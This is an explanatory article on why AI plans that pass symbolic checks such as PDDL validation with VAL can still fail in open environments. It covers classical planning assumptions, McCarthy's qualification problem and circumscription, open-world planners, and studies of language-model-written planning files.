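# Why AI plans that pass symbolic checks can fail in open environments, and how plans are verified for real execution

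## What a symbolic plan check establishes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing and arranging actions so that a system, such as a warehouse robot or a travel-booking program, reaches a goal. The software, called a planner, works from a written description of the starting situation and the available actions. The description of the actions, called an action model, lists what must be true before each action can happen (its preconditions) and what the action changes (its effects). The planner produces a plan, which in the simplest case is a list of actions to carry out in order.

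Planners have bugs, and people and language models write plans too, so researchers also built plan validators, programs that check a finished plan. A validator steps through the plan, confirms that the action model permits each action when its turn comes, and confirms that the goal holds at the end. A plan that passes is valid in the model, but whoever has to run it usually cares whether it will work in an actual kitchen or on a live computer system. A plan can most easily pass the check and still fail in open environments, where nobody can list in advance every object, fact and event that might matter. In the textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024) write that in open, changing domains "plans are expected to fail", and they treat replanning as a normal part of acting.

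### The classical planning task

Most plan checking starts from classical planning, the simplest version of the problem. In the textbook definition, a classical planning domain is a triple Σ = (S, A, γ). S is a finite set of states the world can be in, and A is a finite set of actions. The transition function γ gives the state γ(s, a) that results from doing action a in state s. It has no value when a is impossible in s. For example, a robot cannot take a cup out of a closed cupboard. A planning task adds an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states S_g.

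Running a plan ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩ means applying γ over and over:

s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), …, sₙ = γ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

The plan solves the task if every one of these values exists and the last state, sₙ, belongs to S_g.

On this definition planning is a search for a path through a graph, which sounds easy until one counts the states. Nau and Ghallab, in *Measuring the Performance of Automated Planning Systems*, point out that even very simple problems can have many orders of magnitude more states than the universe has particles. Nobody can write such a graph out. Modellers therefore describe a state as the set of facts that are true in it, and an action as three lists: the facts it requires, the facts it makes true (Add) and the facts it makes false (Del). If the required facts are all in the state s, the next state is

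s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

In words: strike out what the action makes false, then write in what it makes true.

### PDDL

The standard notation for such descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale University produced it for a 1998 planning competition. In the original manual, *PDDL*, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) write that the language is meant to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do. It excludes advice to the planner about how to search.

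A PDDL description comes in two parts. The domain file holds the action model, and the problem file names the objects, the facts true at the start and the goal. One domain file can serve many problems. Here is how a modeller might write the action of taking something out of a cupboard, with question marks for the blanks that particular objects fill:

```
(:action take
  :parameters (?x - item ?c - cupboard)
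  :precondition (and (open ?c) (in ?x ?c) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (in ?x ?c))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The manual adds two rules. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact that the problem file does not list as initially true starts out false, unless the domain explicitly opts out. An action changes only the facts that its effects mention.

Under the closed-world rule, a planner treats any fact missing from the problem file as false, so one omitted line can put a goal out of reach. *pddl2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) illustrates the language with a truck that must get from Rome to Paris on half a tank of fuel, enough for a single drive. In the printed problem file, the line stating that the truck can drive directly from Rome to Paris misspells "accessible". A syntax checker would flag the unknown word. If the line had been missing instead,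 the checker would have found no error, but the planner would have had no direct road to Paris and could not have reached the goal.

### How VAL checks a plan

The best-known validator for PDDL is VAL. Maria Fox and Derek Long organised the 2002 planning competition, which left them with roughly 5,000 plans to check, and they needed a program to do it. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe the tool and its later extensions. For an ordinary sequence of actions the procedure is short:

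1. Read the domain file, the problem file and the plan, and fill in each action's blanks with the objects the plan names.
2. Set the current state to the facts listed in the problem file.
3. Take the next action and test its preconditions against the current state. If one of them is false, the plan fails.
4. If they all hold, delete the facts the action makes false, add the facts it makes true and update any numbers. The result is the new current state.
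5. Repeat until the plan runs out, then test whether the goal holds in the final state.

When actions overlap or take time, VAL also checks their timing. In every case, the plan is finite and VAL only has to follow it, so checking a plan is much easier than finding one.

Suppose a household robot must put a cup on the table. The cup is in a closed cupboard, and the robot's hand is empty. The plan has three actions: open the cupboard, take the cup, and put it on the table.

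| Action | Facts it requires | Facts that hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | cupboard closed; cup in cupboard; hand empty |
| open the cupboard | cupboard closed; hand empty | cupboard open; cup in cupboard; hand empty |
| take the cup | cupboard open; cup in cupboard; hand empty | cupboard open; holding cup |
| put the cup on the table | holding cup | cupboard open; cup on table; hand empty |

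Each action finds its required facts in the row above it, and the last row contains the goal, "cup on table". The plan passes. (It also leaves the cupboard door standing open. The goal does not mention the door, so the check has nothing to object to.)

Without its first action, the plan begins with "take the cup", which requires the cupboard to be open. The starting facts do not include "cupboard open", so it is false under the closed-world assumption, and the plan fails at its first step. The definitions give no result for an action with an unmet precondition, so there is no state after the failure to reason about.

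VAL can also generate advice at this point. For the shortened cup plan, the advice would be to make "cupboard open" true before the robot takes the cup. Howey and his co-authors added this feature because real preconditions can be long and one wrong fact is hard to spot. In their example, a factory machine's start action has a complicated precondition and fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. The advice gives the missing condition, and a person or another program generally has to find an action that makes it true. Where only one action could do so, as with the cupboard, Howey and his co-authors have the repair made directly.

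### Executable and valid

A plan can also fail the check because it doesn't reach the goal. If the plan keeps "open the cupboard" and "take the cup" but drops the final action, every precondition holds when it is needed, but the robot ends up in the kitchen still holding the cup. Fox and Long distinguish executable plans from valid ones. A plan is executable in the model if every action's preconditions hold in the modelled state when the action is due. It is valid in the model if it is executable and the goal holds in the final modelled state.

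In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained a small language model to write plans and measured how often the plans were executable and how often they were valid. On two planning domains absent from its training, one version of the model wrote executable plans 100% of the time and valid plans 0% of the time. That version had learned to spell out each action's conditions and effects, which evidently helped it keep its steps legal without bringing it closer to the goal. The model is far behind current ones, so the figures don't indicate what language models can do now, but they do show that a high rate of executable plans doesn't mean the plans reach their goals. Even an empty plan is executable, so to avoid inflating the executable rate with trivial plans, the researchers counted only plans with more than three actions, a rule that would have excluded the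 cup plan.

Executability also depends on how the modeller wrote the action. The 1998 PDDL manual has an example in which someone puts objects into a briefcase. The action's only precondition is that the object is not the briefcase itself. The requirement that the object be in the same place as the briefcase is a condition on the effect. A plan can therefore include putting a dictionary into a briefcase on the other side of town, and that step is executable but changes nothing. If the modeller had made the location requirement a precondition, the same plan would have failed at that step.

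### The assumptions of classical planning

Tracing facts through a table this way makes sense only under simplifying assumptions about the world. Nau and Ghallab list eight, A0 to A7, that together define classical planning. The examples here are all from the robot's kitchen.

| | Assumption | What it requires | How a kitchen can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Finite | The system has a finite number of states. | The robot can fill the cup to any level, and there is no end to the possible levels. |
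| A1 | Fully observable | The controller has complete knowledge of the current state. | The cupboard is shut, and the robot cannot see whether the cup is inside. |
| A2 | Deterministic | An action done in a given state has only one possible result. | The gripper usually holds the cup, but sometimes the cup slips. |
| A3 | Static | Nothing changes unless the controller acts. | Someone else takes the cup while the robot is crossing the room. |
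| A4 | Attainment goals | Only the final state counts. | The owner wants the cup on the table and also wants the robot to stay off the wet floor on the way. |
| A5 | Sequential plans | A plan is a fixed, finite list of actions in order. | The robot needs a plan with a branch: if the cup is not in this cupboard, try the next one. |
| A6 | Implicit time | Actions and events take no time. | The door takes two seconds to swing open, and the arm must wait for it. |
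| A7 | Offline planning | The planner ignores any change that occurs while it is planning. | Someone moves the cup to the dishwasher before the planner has finished. |

Together, A1 and A2 imply that the controller can predict every later state with certainty and needs no further observations, because the initial state is completely known and every action has one result. Nau and Ghallab call this open-loop control, in which the controller sends out actions and gets no feedback. Every row of the cup table after the first is such a prediction. If the first row is wrong, or one of the actions has a different result, every row below may be wrong too.

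Most practical problems break several of the assumptions at once. In the card game bridge, the player who plans the hand does not know which opponent holds which cards, and a tree of all possible sequences of play has about 2.3 × 10²⁴ endings on average. Ships move at the same time and take longer in bad weather. When Nau and Ghallab were writing in 2004, people still planned ship movements by hand with the help of simulation tools.

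A plan can still work when an assumption is violated. When a machine tool cuts metal, the result varies a little at random, which violates A2. Engineers specify tolerances, and within those the planner can treat the cut as having one result. The modeller can also include events that are certain to happen. If the cupboard door always swings shut by itself, the modeller can add that to the effects of opening it. The 2024 textbook argues that few if any real environments satisfy all the assumptions, but that classical models are much easier to build and use than the alternatives, and the errors they cause may be acceptable if they are rare and do little harm. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on someone knowing how rare and how harmful the errors are, and a plan validator does not provide that information.

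Richer notations relax some of the eight assumptions. PDDL2.1, which Fox and Long designed for the 2002 competition, has numbers and actions that take time, so A0 and A6 no longer hold in their strict form. Howey and his co-authors used VAL to check plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander, including whether the battery's charge would stay above a minimum as solar power and consumption rose and fell. Such a check is far more informative than one on a list of true and false facts, but it still tests the plan against equations that somebody wrote for the battery.

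Nau and Ghallab also warn that planning algorithms usually depend on further assumptions that the representation leaves unstated. The most basic is that the model is correct. A0 to A7 describe a kind of system, so they do not guarantee this. A kitchen could satisfy all eight, with nothing hidden, random or moving, and still have a cupboard that opens only with a key. The example's action model would then be wrong for that kitchen.

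Another tacit assumption is the persistence rule from PDDL, which Fox and Long call the STRIPS assumption, after an early planning system. Without it, a modeller would have to list, for every action, all the facts that the action leaves unchanged. But the rule can also make the modelled state wrong. Suppose a saucer is on top of the cup. The "take" action refers only to the cup and the hand, so in the modelled state the saucer is still in the cupboard after the robot takes the cup. In the real kitchen, the saucer comes out with the cup or falls.

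### From "valid in the model" to "works in the environment"

A plan works in the environment if the robot or program can carry it out where it actually runs, and if doing so achieves what somebody wanted there. To get from a passed check to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The plan is valid in the model.
2. The model matches the environment in every respect that matters to the plan.
3. The goal as written is what the person wanted.
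4. The robot or program carries out the actions as the model describes them.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows, as the cup plan shows. The facts listed at the start are true of the kitchen because the model matches it, and they include everything required to open the cupboard because the plan is valid. The robot opens the cupboard as described and the kitchen changes as the model predicts, so the second row of the table is also true of the kitchen. The same reasoning applies to taking the cup and putting it down. At the end, "cup on table" is true of the kitchen, and the owner is satisfied because the written goal is what they wanted.

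A validator establishes only that a plan is valid in the model. Suppose VAL is given the same two PDDL files and the same plan for four different kitchens. The first kitchen matches the files. In the second, the cupboard has a lock that no precondition mentions. In the third, the cup reaches the table, but it is dirty and the owner wanted to drink from it. In the fourth, the gripper closes beside the cup and picks up nothing. VAL passes the plan all four times because the files and the plan are its only inputs, and they are identical in each case. Improving the checking program would not change this, because its inputs don't describe the differences between the kitchens.

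The same goes for a planner mathematically proven to produce only valid plans, and for arrangements such as LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and an external verifier accepts or rejects them. Both can make the first premise very secure. Fox and Long acknowledged the limit when they discussed how precisely a plan can state its times. They wrote that some abstraction is unavoidable because a planner works with "models of the world and not the physical world itself".

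The fourth premise requires more of the robot than the plan's wording suggests. An action like "open" takes up one line in a plan, but a robot needs a long series of movements to perform it. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describe how a robot opens a door. It has to move close to the knob, identify the type of door, grasp the knob, turn it, pull, and back away while keeping hold, monitoring as it goes. They distinguish descriptive models, which state when an action is feasible and what it achieves, from operational models, which state how to perform it. A PDDL action model is descriptive, so a validator can confirm that "open" belongs at that point in the plan but has no information about whether this robot can open this door.

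In practice, a wrong model is not always easy to distinguish from a badly performed action. If the cup slips out of the gripper, one engineer may say that the robot failed to do what the model describes, and another that the model should have included slipping as a possible result. In both cases, one can no longer infer that the plan will reach its goal from the fact that it passed the symbolic check. The distinction matters mainly for deciding what to fix.

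Finishing a plan also does not show that the goal has been reached. The textbook gives a simple procedure for running a plan, in which the machine observes the current state before each action and stops if the action's preconditions do not hold. The procedure reports success when no actions are left. The textbook includes a separate test for the goal only as an optional extra line.

A failed check doesn't prove that a plan wouldn't work, either. If somebody has left the cupboard open but the problem file still lists it as closed, a plan without the "open" action is invalid in the model, yet the robot could carry it out.

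## Facts, objects and conditions the model leaves out

A child lock on the cupboard would make the cup plan fail, even if the modeller wrote down every other condition correctly. Someone proofreading the PDDL files would find no incorrect line, because the problem is a condition the files omit.

Omissions like this are hard to avoid in an open environment such as a family kitchen, because a modeller can't foresee every change. People buy new gadgets, push a chair in front of the cupboard or fit a lock when a baby starts to crawl. A game of chess, by contrast, is a closed environment because the rules fix the pieces and the moves.

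A PDDL problem lists the facts that are true at the start, and under the closed-world assumption any fact not on the list is treated as false. This saves a lot of work, because a modeller who writes that the cup is in the cupboard does not also have to write that it is not in the sink, the oven or the fridge.

### False, unknown and inexpressible facts

The rule works well for facts that are false but badly for facts that nobody has checked, and it does not apply to facts that the model cannot represent.

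| Kind of fact | In the kitchen | In the PDDL files |
|---|---|---|
| False | The cup is not in the sink. | "Cup in sink" is unlisted and therefore false, which is correct. |
| Unknown | Nobody has looked to see whether the cup is in the cupboard. | The modeller either lists "cup in cupboard" or leaves it out, so the files treat a guess as settled. |
| Inexpressible | The cupboard has a child lock. | The action model has no predicate for locks, so nobody can list the fact as true or as false. |

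Ghallab and colleagues provide a flag, `:open-world`, for domains that do not use the closed-world assumption. Planning.wiki, an online guide to PDDL, rates planners' support for the flag as poor or non-existent. Even good support would help only with facts that the files can express but whose truth is unknown, such as "cup in cupboard". It would not help with "cupboard locked", because the files have no vocabulary for stating it.

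In the model, the robot can open the cupboard if the cupboard is closed and the robot's hand is empty. Both conditions are true, so the plan passes. When the robot pulls, the door moves a centimetre and stops, and the camera shows the cupboard still closed. If the planner starts again from the observed state, it has the same facts as before: the cupboard is closed, the cup is inside and the hand is empty. It can return the same three actions, the validator will pass them, and the robot will pull at the door again. Replanning helps when a failure changes something in the modelled state, but this failure changes nothing that the model can represent.

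A modeller who hears about the lock might rewrite the action:

```
(:action open-cupboard
  :parameters (?c - cupboard)
  :precondition (and (closed ?c) (hand-empty)
                     (not (locked ?c)))
  :effect (and (open ?c) (not (closed ?c))))
```

On its own, this makes no difference. The closed-world assumption makes "locked" false unless the problem file states that this cupboard is locked, so the plan still passes. Once that fact is added, the planner avoids pulling at the locked door, but it has no way to reach the cup until the modeller also adds an unlocking action.

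Action models in current research have the same gap. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the action model used for a simulated household. In that model, an agent can open an object if the object is openable and shut, and the agent is next to it with a free hand. No predicate describes locks. That may do no harm in the simulator, but the cup plan would pass a check against the same model even if the kitchen had a child lock.

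### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued that adding missing preconditions one at a time, such as those about locks, would never produce a complete list. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he starts from the common-sense rule that if people get into a boat on one shore, something propels it to another shore, and they get out, they will be on the other shore. The rule fails if the boat leaks or has no oars. Even if those conditions are added, a critic can demand another, such as that no passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

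Applied to the cupboard, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take any finite list of preconditions for opening the cupboard.
2. Describe a situation in which every item on the list holds and the door still does not open. If the list covers locks, somebody has painted the door shut. If it covers paint, the handle comes off in the gripper.
3. Add a precondition that rules the situation out.
4. The new list is also finite, so return to step 2.

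This argument is not a mathematical proof, because it depends on step 2, which McCarthy supports with examples. *Circumscription* (1980) calls the number of qualifications "impractical and implausible", which is weaker than calling it infinite. Step 2 also fails in a puzzle or a simulator, where the designer's rules determine what can stop an action and a long enough list can cover every case. It is hard to deny for a real kitchen, because that would mean claiming that somebody has thought of everything that could keep a cupboard door shut.

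The single precondition "nothing prevents the door from opening" could cover every case, because it is true whenever the action would work, but no sensor can check it. McCarthy also admits that, read literally, a statement of this kind means only that a tool can be used unless it can't.

Adding more conditions also causes problems. McCarthy points out that a rule for rowboats with all its conditions about oars and rowlocks would be almost impossible to apply. In PDDL, the modeller's wording of each condition determines which kind of mistake the check makes when information is missing. If the precondition is "hinge intact", someone has to list that fact for every cupboard in the house, and one forgotten line makes the validator reject a plan that would have worked. If the precondition is "hinge not broken", nobody has to list anything, but the validator can accept a plan that relies on a broken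 hinge nobody has reported.

The PDDL manual partly addresses this problem by letting a modeller mark an action so that the planner may not assume it is possible just because its preconditions hold. The planner can then use the action only as part of a larger one written out beforehand. Ghallab and colleagues explain that the marker is for cases where "we do not really know all the preconditions" but do know some standard contexts in which they are sure to hold. A household robot, for example, might take cups only as part of a well-tested routine for fetching them. This precaution is reasonable in kitchens like those where people tested the routine, but someone still has to judge whether a particular kitchen is similar enough.

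A model can leave out opportunities as well as obstacles. *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of McCarthy's 1980 paper, discusses an old puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that holds two. McCarthy imagines giving it to someone who suggests walking upstream to a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When McCarthy excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. When McCarthy shows him the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. A planner working from a closed list of objects and conditions would consider neither the bridge nor the leak. It would miss an easier plan if there were a bridge, and if the boat leaked, its plan would pass the check but the boat would sink.

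### Acting by default

People don't check every part of a boat before crossing a river. They assume it will work unless something prevents it, and they change their minds if they see water coming in. McCarthy wanted programs to reason this way, but found that ordinary logic does not allow it. In ordinary logic, any conclusion that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added, so learning about a leak could never cancel the conclusion that the boat is usable.

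His proposal, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to conclusions that later facts can overturn. Let P(z) mean "z prevents the robot from opening the cupboard", and let A(P) stand for all the recorded facts about such obstacles. Circumscribing P in A gives

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀z (Φ(z) → P(z))] → ∀z (P(z) → Φ(z))

where Φ is any candidate collection of obstacles. In words: if a collection fits the recorded facts, and everything in it really is an obstacle, then there are no other obstacles.

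If the record lists no obstacles, the smallest collection of obstacles consistent with it is empty, so the robot concludes that nothing prevents the cupboard from opening. It then applies a separate rule, that the door will open if nothing prevents it, and concludes that the door will open. If somebody later records that a child lock prevents this, the smallest consistent collection contains only the lock. The robot can conclude that the lock is the only obstacle, but it can no longer conclude that the door will open.

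This is a good answer to the practical side of the qualification problem, because the robot can act without a complete list and make some use of a failure it has no word for. McCarthy accepts that his method requires the language to include "somethings" which may prevent an action, alongside ordinary things like cups and oars. The robot at the locked cupboard can then record that something prevents this door from opening, without any concept of a lock, and try another cupboard or ask the owner instead of pulling again.

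Default reasoning lets the robot act without establishing that its model matches the environment in every respect that matters. McCarthy says the conclusion is correct only if the facts taken into account include all the relevant ones. In a puzzle they do, by convention, but at a real river circumscription is, in his words, "a rule of conjecture". The 1977 paper adds that such conjectures sometimes introduce inconsistency, and that nobody had yet studied when it is plausible to make them.

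The robot may also learn of an obstacle only by running into it. That is acceptable if the worst outcome is a door that stays shut, but much less so if the robot discovers a leak in its boat in the middle of a river. McCarthy notes that a program could look for more facts before acting on its conjecture, but his rule does not determine how long it should look.

McCarthy did not think it would be better to give each obstacle a probability. He doubted that a situation as odd as the one in the puzzle has a probability, and he observed that people settle on the normal reading of a problem before bridges or sea monsters occur to them. The second point seems stronger for planning. A designer can estimate how often cupboards have child locks once somebody has mentioned them, but cannot assign a probability to an obstacle that nobody has thought of.

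### Revising the model after a failure

SCOPE, a system built by Zhan and colleagues, implements a similar approach. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) looks at the scene and writes a PDDL problem file, then either explores further or writes a plan. A validator of the same type as VAL checks the plan against the files. The simulated robot carries out the plan, and if an action fails, the simulator reports the problem, for example that the object is out of reach. The model uses the validator's errors and the simulator's messages to revise the plan, the listed facts, or both. A separate memory records which facts were involved in earlier failures, to help with later tasks.

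Zhan and colleagues compared SCOPE with three other systems on household tasks from two benchmarks, VirtualHome and ALFRED. They built three settings:

- **Static:** nothing changes except through the agent's own actions.
- **Dynamic:** some states change while the agent is working. The paper does not specify which states changed or how often.
- **Open-ended:** the agent does a series of tasks in three phases, each with its own category, such as food or housekeeping. The tasks in each phase need an action, or a related condition, that is missing from the symbols the agent starts with. The simulated house resets after every task, but the agent keeps its memory.

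The percentages below are for the basic VirtualHome scenes, which are 57 tasks that an agent can finish in a single room.

| System | How it plans | Static | Dynamic | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NESYC | Classical planner | 90.1 | 77.8 | 56.3 |
| SCOPE | Vision-language model, with validator and execution feedback | 88.2 | 85.4 | 87.6 |
| ISR-LLM | Vision-language model, with validator feedback | 65.8 | 61.7 | 58.1 |
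| VILA | Vision-language model alone | 55.4 | 52.3 | 47.8 |

The classical planner did best when the model was fairly complete and stable, but it lost its lead as soon as the environment began to change. It beat ISR-LLM by 24 points in the static setting and fell slightly behind it in the open-ended one. NESYC did well early in the series, then dropped sharply when a new phase began. The researchers' explanation is that a classical planner cannot find a plan when a necessary fact is missing, and cannot identify the missing fact for the vision-language model.

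SCOPE's designers also designed the test and ran the competing systems themselves. The open-ended setting withholds exactly the kind of information that SCOPE is meant to recover, so SCOPE's lead is unsurprising. In the larger VirtualHome scenes, NESYC scored 84.3% in the static setting and 50.9% in the open-ended one. In basic ALFRED scenes, it scored 50.1% in the open-ended setting, against SCOPE's 80.8%. The size of NESYC's drop depends on how many tasks need a withheld action, which the researchers chose, so the direction of the result is easier to trust than the size. All the systems used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so the absolute scores matter less than the pattern.

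In the basic open-ended VirtualHome scenes, SCOPE's files were complete enough for a classical planner to produce a valid plan in 95.8% of tasks, but they contained only 65.5% of the facts that the benchmark or human experts had marked as relevant to the task. A model can therefore support valid plans while missing about a third of the relevant facts.

The researchers also warn against revising the facts from the validator's errors alone, because this can widen the gap between the files and the environment. For example, if the validator rejects "take the cup" because the file does not list the cup as grabbable, adding that line removes the error whether or not the robot can grab the cup. The new line is tested only when the robot tries to grab it. In their experiment, however, the system met 80.3% of individual goal conditions with validator feedback alone, only slightly below the 82.1% it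 met with both kinds of feedback.

SCOPE would still have trouble with the child lock if it had only the predicates in the published VirtualHome file. After the door failed to open, the nearest available correction would be to remove the fact that the cupboard is openable. That would stop the robot from pulling at the door, but it would also rule out every plan that opens the cupboard, including the right one, which is to release the lock first. Outside a simulator, the robot also gets no error message and has to work out from its sensors that an action failed and why, which Zhan and colleagues list among their system's limitations.

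### When the missing word is in the goal

A planner can also fail before execution begins because the goal and the action model use different words for the same condition. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) ran the classical planner Fast Downward on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household that the agent has to explore to find things. Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose goal words appeared in the action model, which included putting objects in places and examining them under a lamp. It solved none of the other 75 tasks (31 cleaning, 23 heating and 21 cooling), in which the goal and the action model used different words for the same condition, such as "hot" and "heated".

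If no action in the model has the effect "heated", no sequence of actions can make "heated" true. Nukapotula and colleagues call this failure "complete rather than gradual", and a better search algorithm would not fix it.

The researchers' own system, EvoPlan, solved 98.5% of the same 134 tasks. It uses a language model to propose and repair plans, and VAL to decide whether they are valid. When the vocabularies differ, EvoPlan makes one additional request to the language model for a table of matching words, then rewrites the goal using that table. The table probably accounts for most of EvoPlan's success. Fast Downward, which the researchers ran without the table, solved every household task they gave it when the words already matched and the full starting state was available. With the table, it might well have done as well as EvoPlan.

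The household's action model already had actions for heating, cleaning and cooling, so only a translation was missing. A child lock is harder to handle because the model has no equivalent word for it. Somebody will notice when the model lacks a word used in the goal, because the planner can't produce a plan, but when it lacks a word for an obstacle, the plan still passes the check.

### Objects that nobody has listed

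Whole objects can be missing too. Suppose a rescue robot has the goal "every injured person has been reported", but the problem file lists no people because nobody knows who is in the building. Under the closed-world assumption, this means there are no people, so the goal is already true and a validator will accept the empty plan.

Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, in *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot* (2010), worked on this very problem. Their robot had to reach the end of a corridor by a deadline, and partway through it received a further goal, to report any victims in the rooms along the way. They introduced the open-world quantified goal, in which a human expert specifies five things:

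- the kind of place to search, here a zone of the building;
- the kind of object that may turn up, here a human;
- a closure condition, which becomes true once the robot has looked for humans in that zone;
- the facts that would hold of such an object, here that the person is injured and in the zone;
- the goal for each one found, here to report the person, with a reward of 100.

The planner still assumed a closed world, so the researchers had the system add an imaginary object to each zone to represent a person who might be there. The planner then makes a plan to enter the zone, look, and report, but the robot receives only the steps up to and including the look. After the robot looks, the system removes the imaginary object, updates the files with what the robot found, and plans again. The system adds new rooms in a similar way. When the robot detects a doorway, the system adds a room behind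 it to the files and connects the room to the corridor.

The researchers tested the robot in 16 runs with three rooms. One room held a green box representing a victim, one held a blue box representing a healthy person, and the last was empty. They varied the deadline, whether actions had a cost, whether reporting earned a reward, and whether the robot was allowed to skip reporting. Under the shorter deadline, the robot had time for only one room, and it went in on every such run except the two where reporting was optional and earned nothing. The experiment showed that a closed-world planner can pursue goals about people who are not yet in its files, and can weigh the search against other demands. It was too small to show how reliably the robot would find real victims. The closure condition, which Talamadupula and colleagues describe as optimistic, also makes the system treat a room as fully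 searched after one look, even if somebody is lying behind a desk.

Other researchers tried to keep track of where a closed-world assumption is safe. Etzioni, Golden and Weld used sensing to obtain closed-world information about one part of the world at a time. A robot that has seen everything in one cupboard can then treat an unseen cup as absent from that cupboard but possibly present elsewhere. Talamadupula and colleagues describe their goals as complementary to this earlier work. Off and Zhang (2011), in *Open-Ended Domain Model for Continual Forward Search HTN Planning*, proposed a model that can work out which unknown facts are relevant to a task, so that the robot can find them out.

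EvoPlan uses the validator, VAL, to start the search. If a mission involves a backpack whose location is unknown, the problem has no solution as written. VAL cuts the proposed plan to the part that is executable in the model, which is effectively a tour of the building. The robot takes the tour while a camera system looks for the backpack. When the camera system detects it, the program adds its location to the problem file and plans again. In simulation, the robot completed four of five missions to find an object at an unknown position, and three of five in which the problem file declared no objects in advance. The plans in the failed missions were also valid, but the navigation software aborted an attempt to reach a position. Nukapotula and colleagues also report two complete runs with the backpack on a physical robot, which they present as a demonstration that the method can work, not as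 a success rate.

In all these systems, somebody decides beforehand what kinds of things to look for. The rescue robot watches for a list of things, such as doorways, because its designers found that it didn't have enough computing power to watch for everything. A gas leak in one of the rooms would matter a good deal to the mission, but the robot would never add it to the problem file unless gas leaks were on the list.

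## Whether the planning model itself is correct

The cup plan failed because the action model left out the child lock. A model can also be wrong about things it does include. Suppose the modeller forgot the last line of the "take" action, which makes "hand empty" false. In the model, the robot's hand would still count as empty after picking something up, so a planner could have the robot take a cup, a plate and a bowl in a row with one gripper. VAL would pass that plan because it follows the model's rules.

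Engineers use separate words for checking a plan against a model and checking the model against what it represents. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) uses "verification" for checking that a system meets its specified requirements, and "validation" for checking that a model accurately represents what the experts behind it know and want. By these definitions, a plan validator does verification despite its name, because it checks the plan against the action model, which serves as the specification. Validating the model means comparing it with the real environment, such as a kitchen.

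Mistakes are also most likely in the model. In the preface to the *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) reported that "most errors are in domain models", which can be inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate. They gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because each new application tests largely the same planning engine again, whereas people write each domain model for a single application. They added that few tools helped people build domain models, and even fewer helped validate them.

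### What a program can check in a model

Some mistakes in a model show up without a visit to the kitchen. There are four main checks:

| Check | What it tests | A mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether parts of the model contradict each other | The problem file lists the cupboard as both open and closed. |
| Reachability | Whether each action can ever happen | "Take" requires an open cupboard, and no action opens one. |
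| Undesirable plans | Whether the model permits something it should rule out | The robot holds a cup and a plate in one gripper. |
| Equivalence | Whether the model agrees with a trusted reference model | The reference requires an empty hand and this model does not. |

The simplest consistency checks look for undefined words, missing starting values and objects of the wrong type. Contradictions are harder to detect because "open" and "closed" are just two names in PDDL. A program can't flag a cupboard described as both unless someone has specified that the two exclude each other.

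A simple test for unreachable actions works like this:

1. Collect the facts that are true at the start.
2. Find every action whose required facts are all in the collection, and add the facts it makes true. Never remove anything.
3. Repeat until the collection stops growing.

The test assumes that facts never become false once they are true. If an action still lacks a required fact at the end, even under this assumption, it can never happen. But the test can miss some impossible actions, such as one that requires the cupboard to be open and closed at once, if each required fact is true at some point.

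A modeller can look for undesirable plans by writing the unwanted situation as a goal and running the planner. With the faulty "take" action, the planner finds a plan for the goal "holding cup and holding plate", and that plan demonstrates the bug. If an exhaustive search finds no plan, the situation cannot arise in the model from that starting state. Model checking, which explores the states a system can reach and looks for violations of a stated rule, does the same for larger models. Cesta and colleagues cite its use on the domain models of NASA's Remote Agent Experiment, which put planning software in charge of a spacecraft.

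Cesta and colleagues' own planner, MrSPOCK, shows why checking the model is useful. It helps plan months of operations for the Mars Express orbiter, whose mission rules require maintenance windows to be between two and five orbits apart. The planner's domain description omits this rule, which a separate solving procedure enforces. A plan with maintenance on every orbit could match the domain description and still break the rule. The researchers added checks on both the model and the finished plans.

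Such a check covers only the situations someone thought to forbid. Marcel Becker and Douglas Smith, in a paper for the workshop Fox and colleagues organised, suggested also animating the model so its author can watch it run and notice unexpected behaviour. They expected this to reduce modelling mistakes but not eliminate them, because a simulation will probably not cover every scenario.

### When a language model writes the PDDL

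A person who describes a warehouse in PDDL can check the description by walking around the warehouse. A language model can write PDDL files quickly for every new task, but it works from a paragraph of text and may misread it. If the user wants the cup on the table and the language model writes "cup on shelf" as the goal, the planner will find a plan that puts the cup on the shelf, and VAL will pass it because the plan achieves the written goal.

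Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured how often the files miss the meaning of the text. They gave language models a description of a task and the correct domain file, and asked only for the problem file. The tasks were variations on three standard puzzles: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote,

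- 96.1% followed the grammar of PDDL,
- 94.4% had a solution,
- 24.8% matched the task in the text.

Earlier studies often judged generated PDDL by whether a planner could solve it. About 70% of GPT-4o's files would have passed that test even though they didn't match the task.

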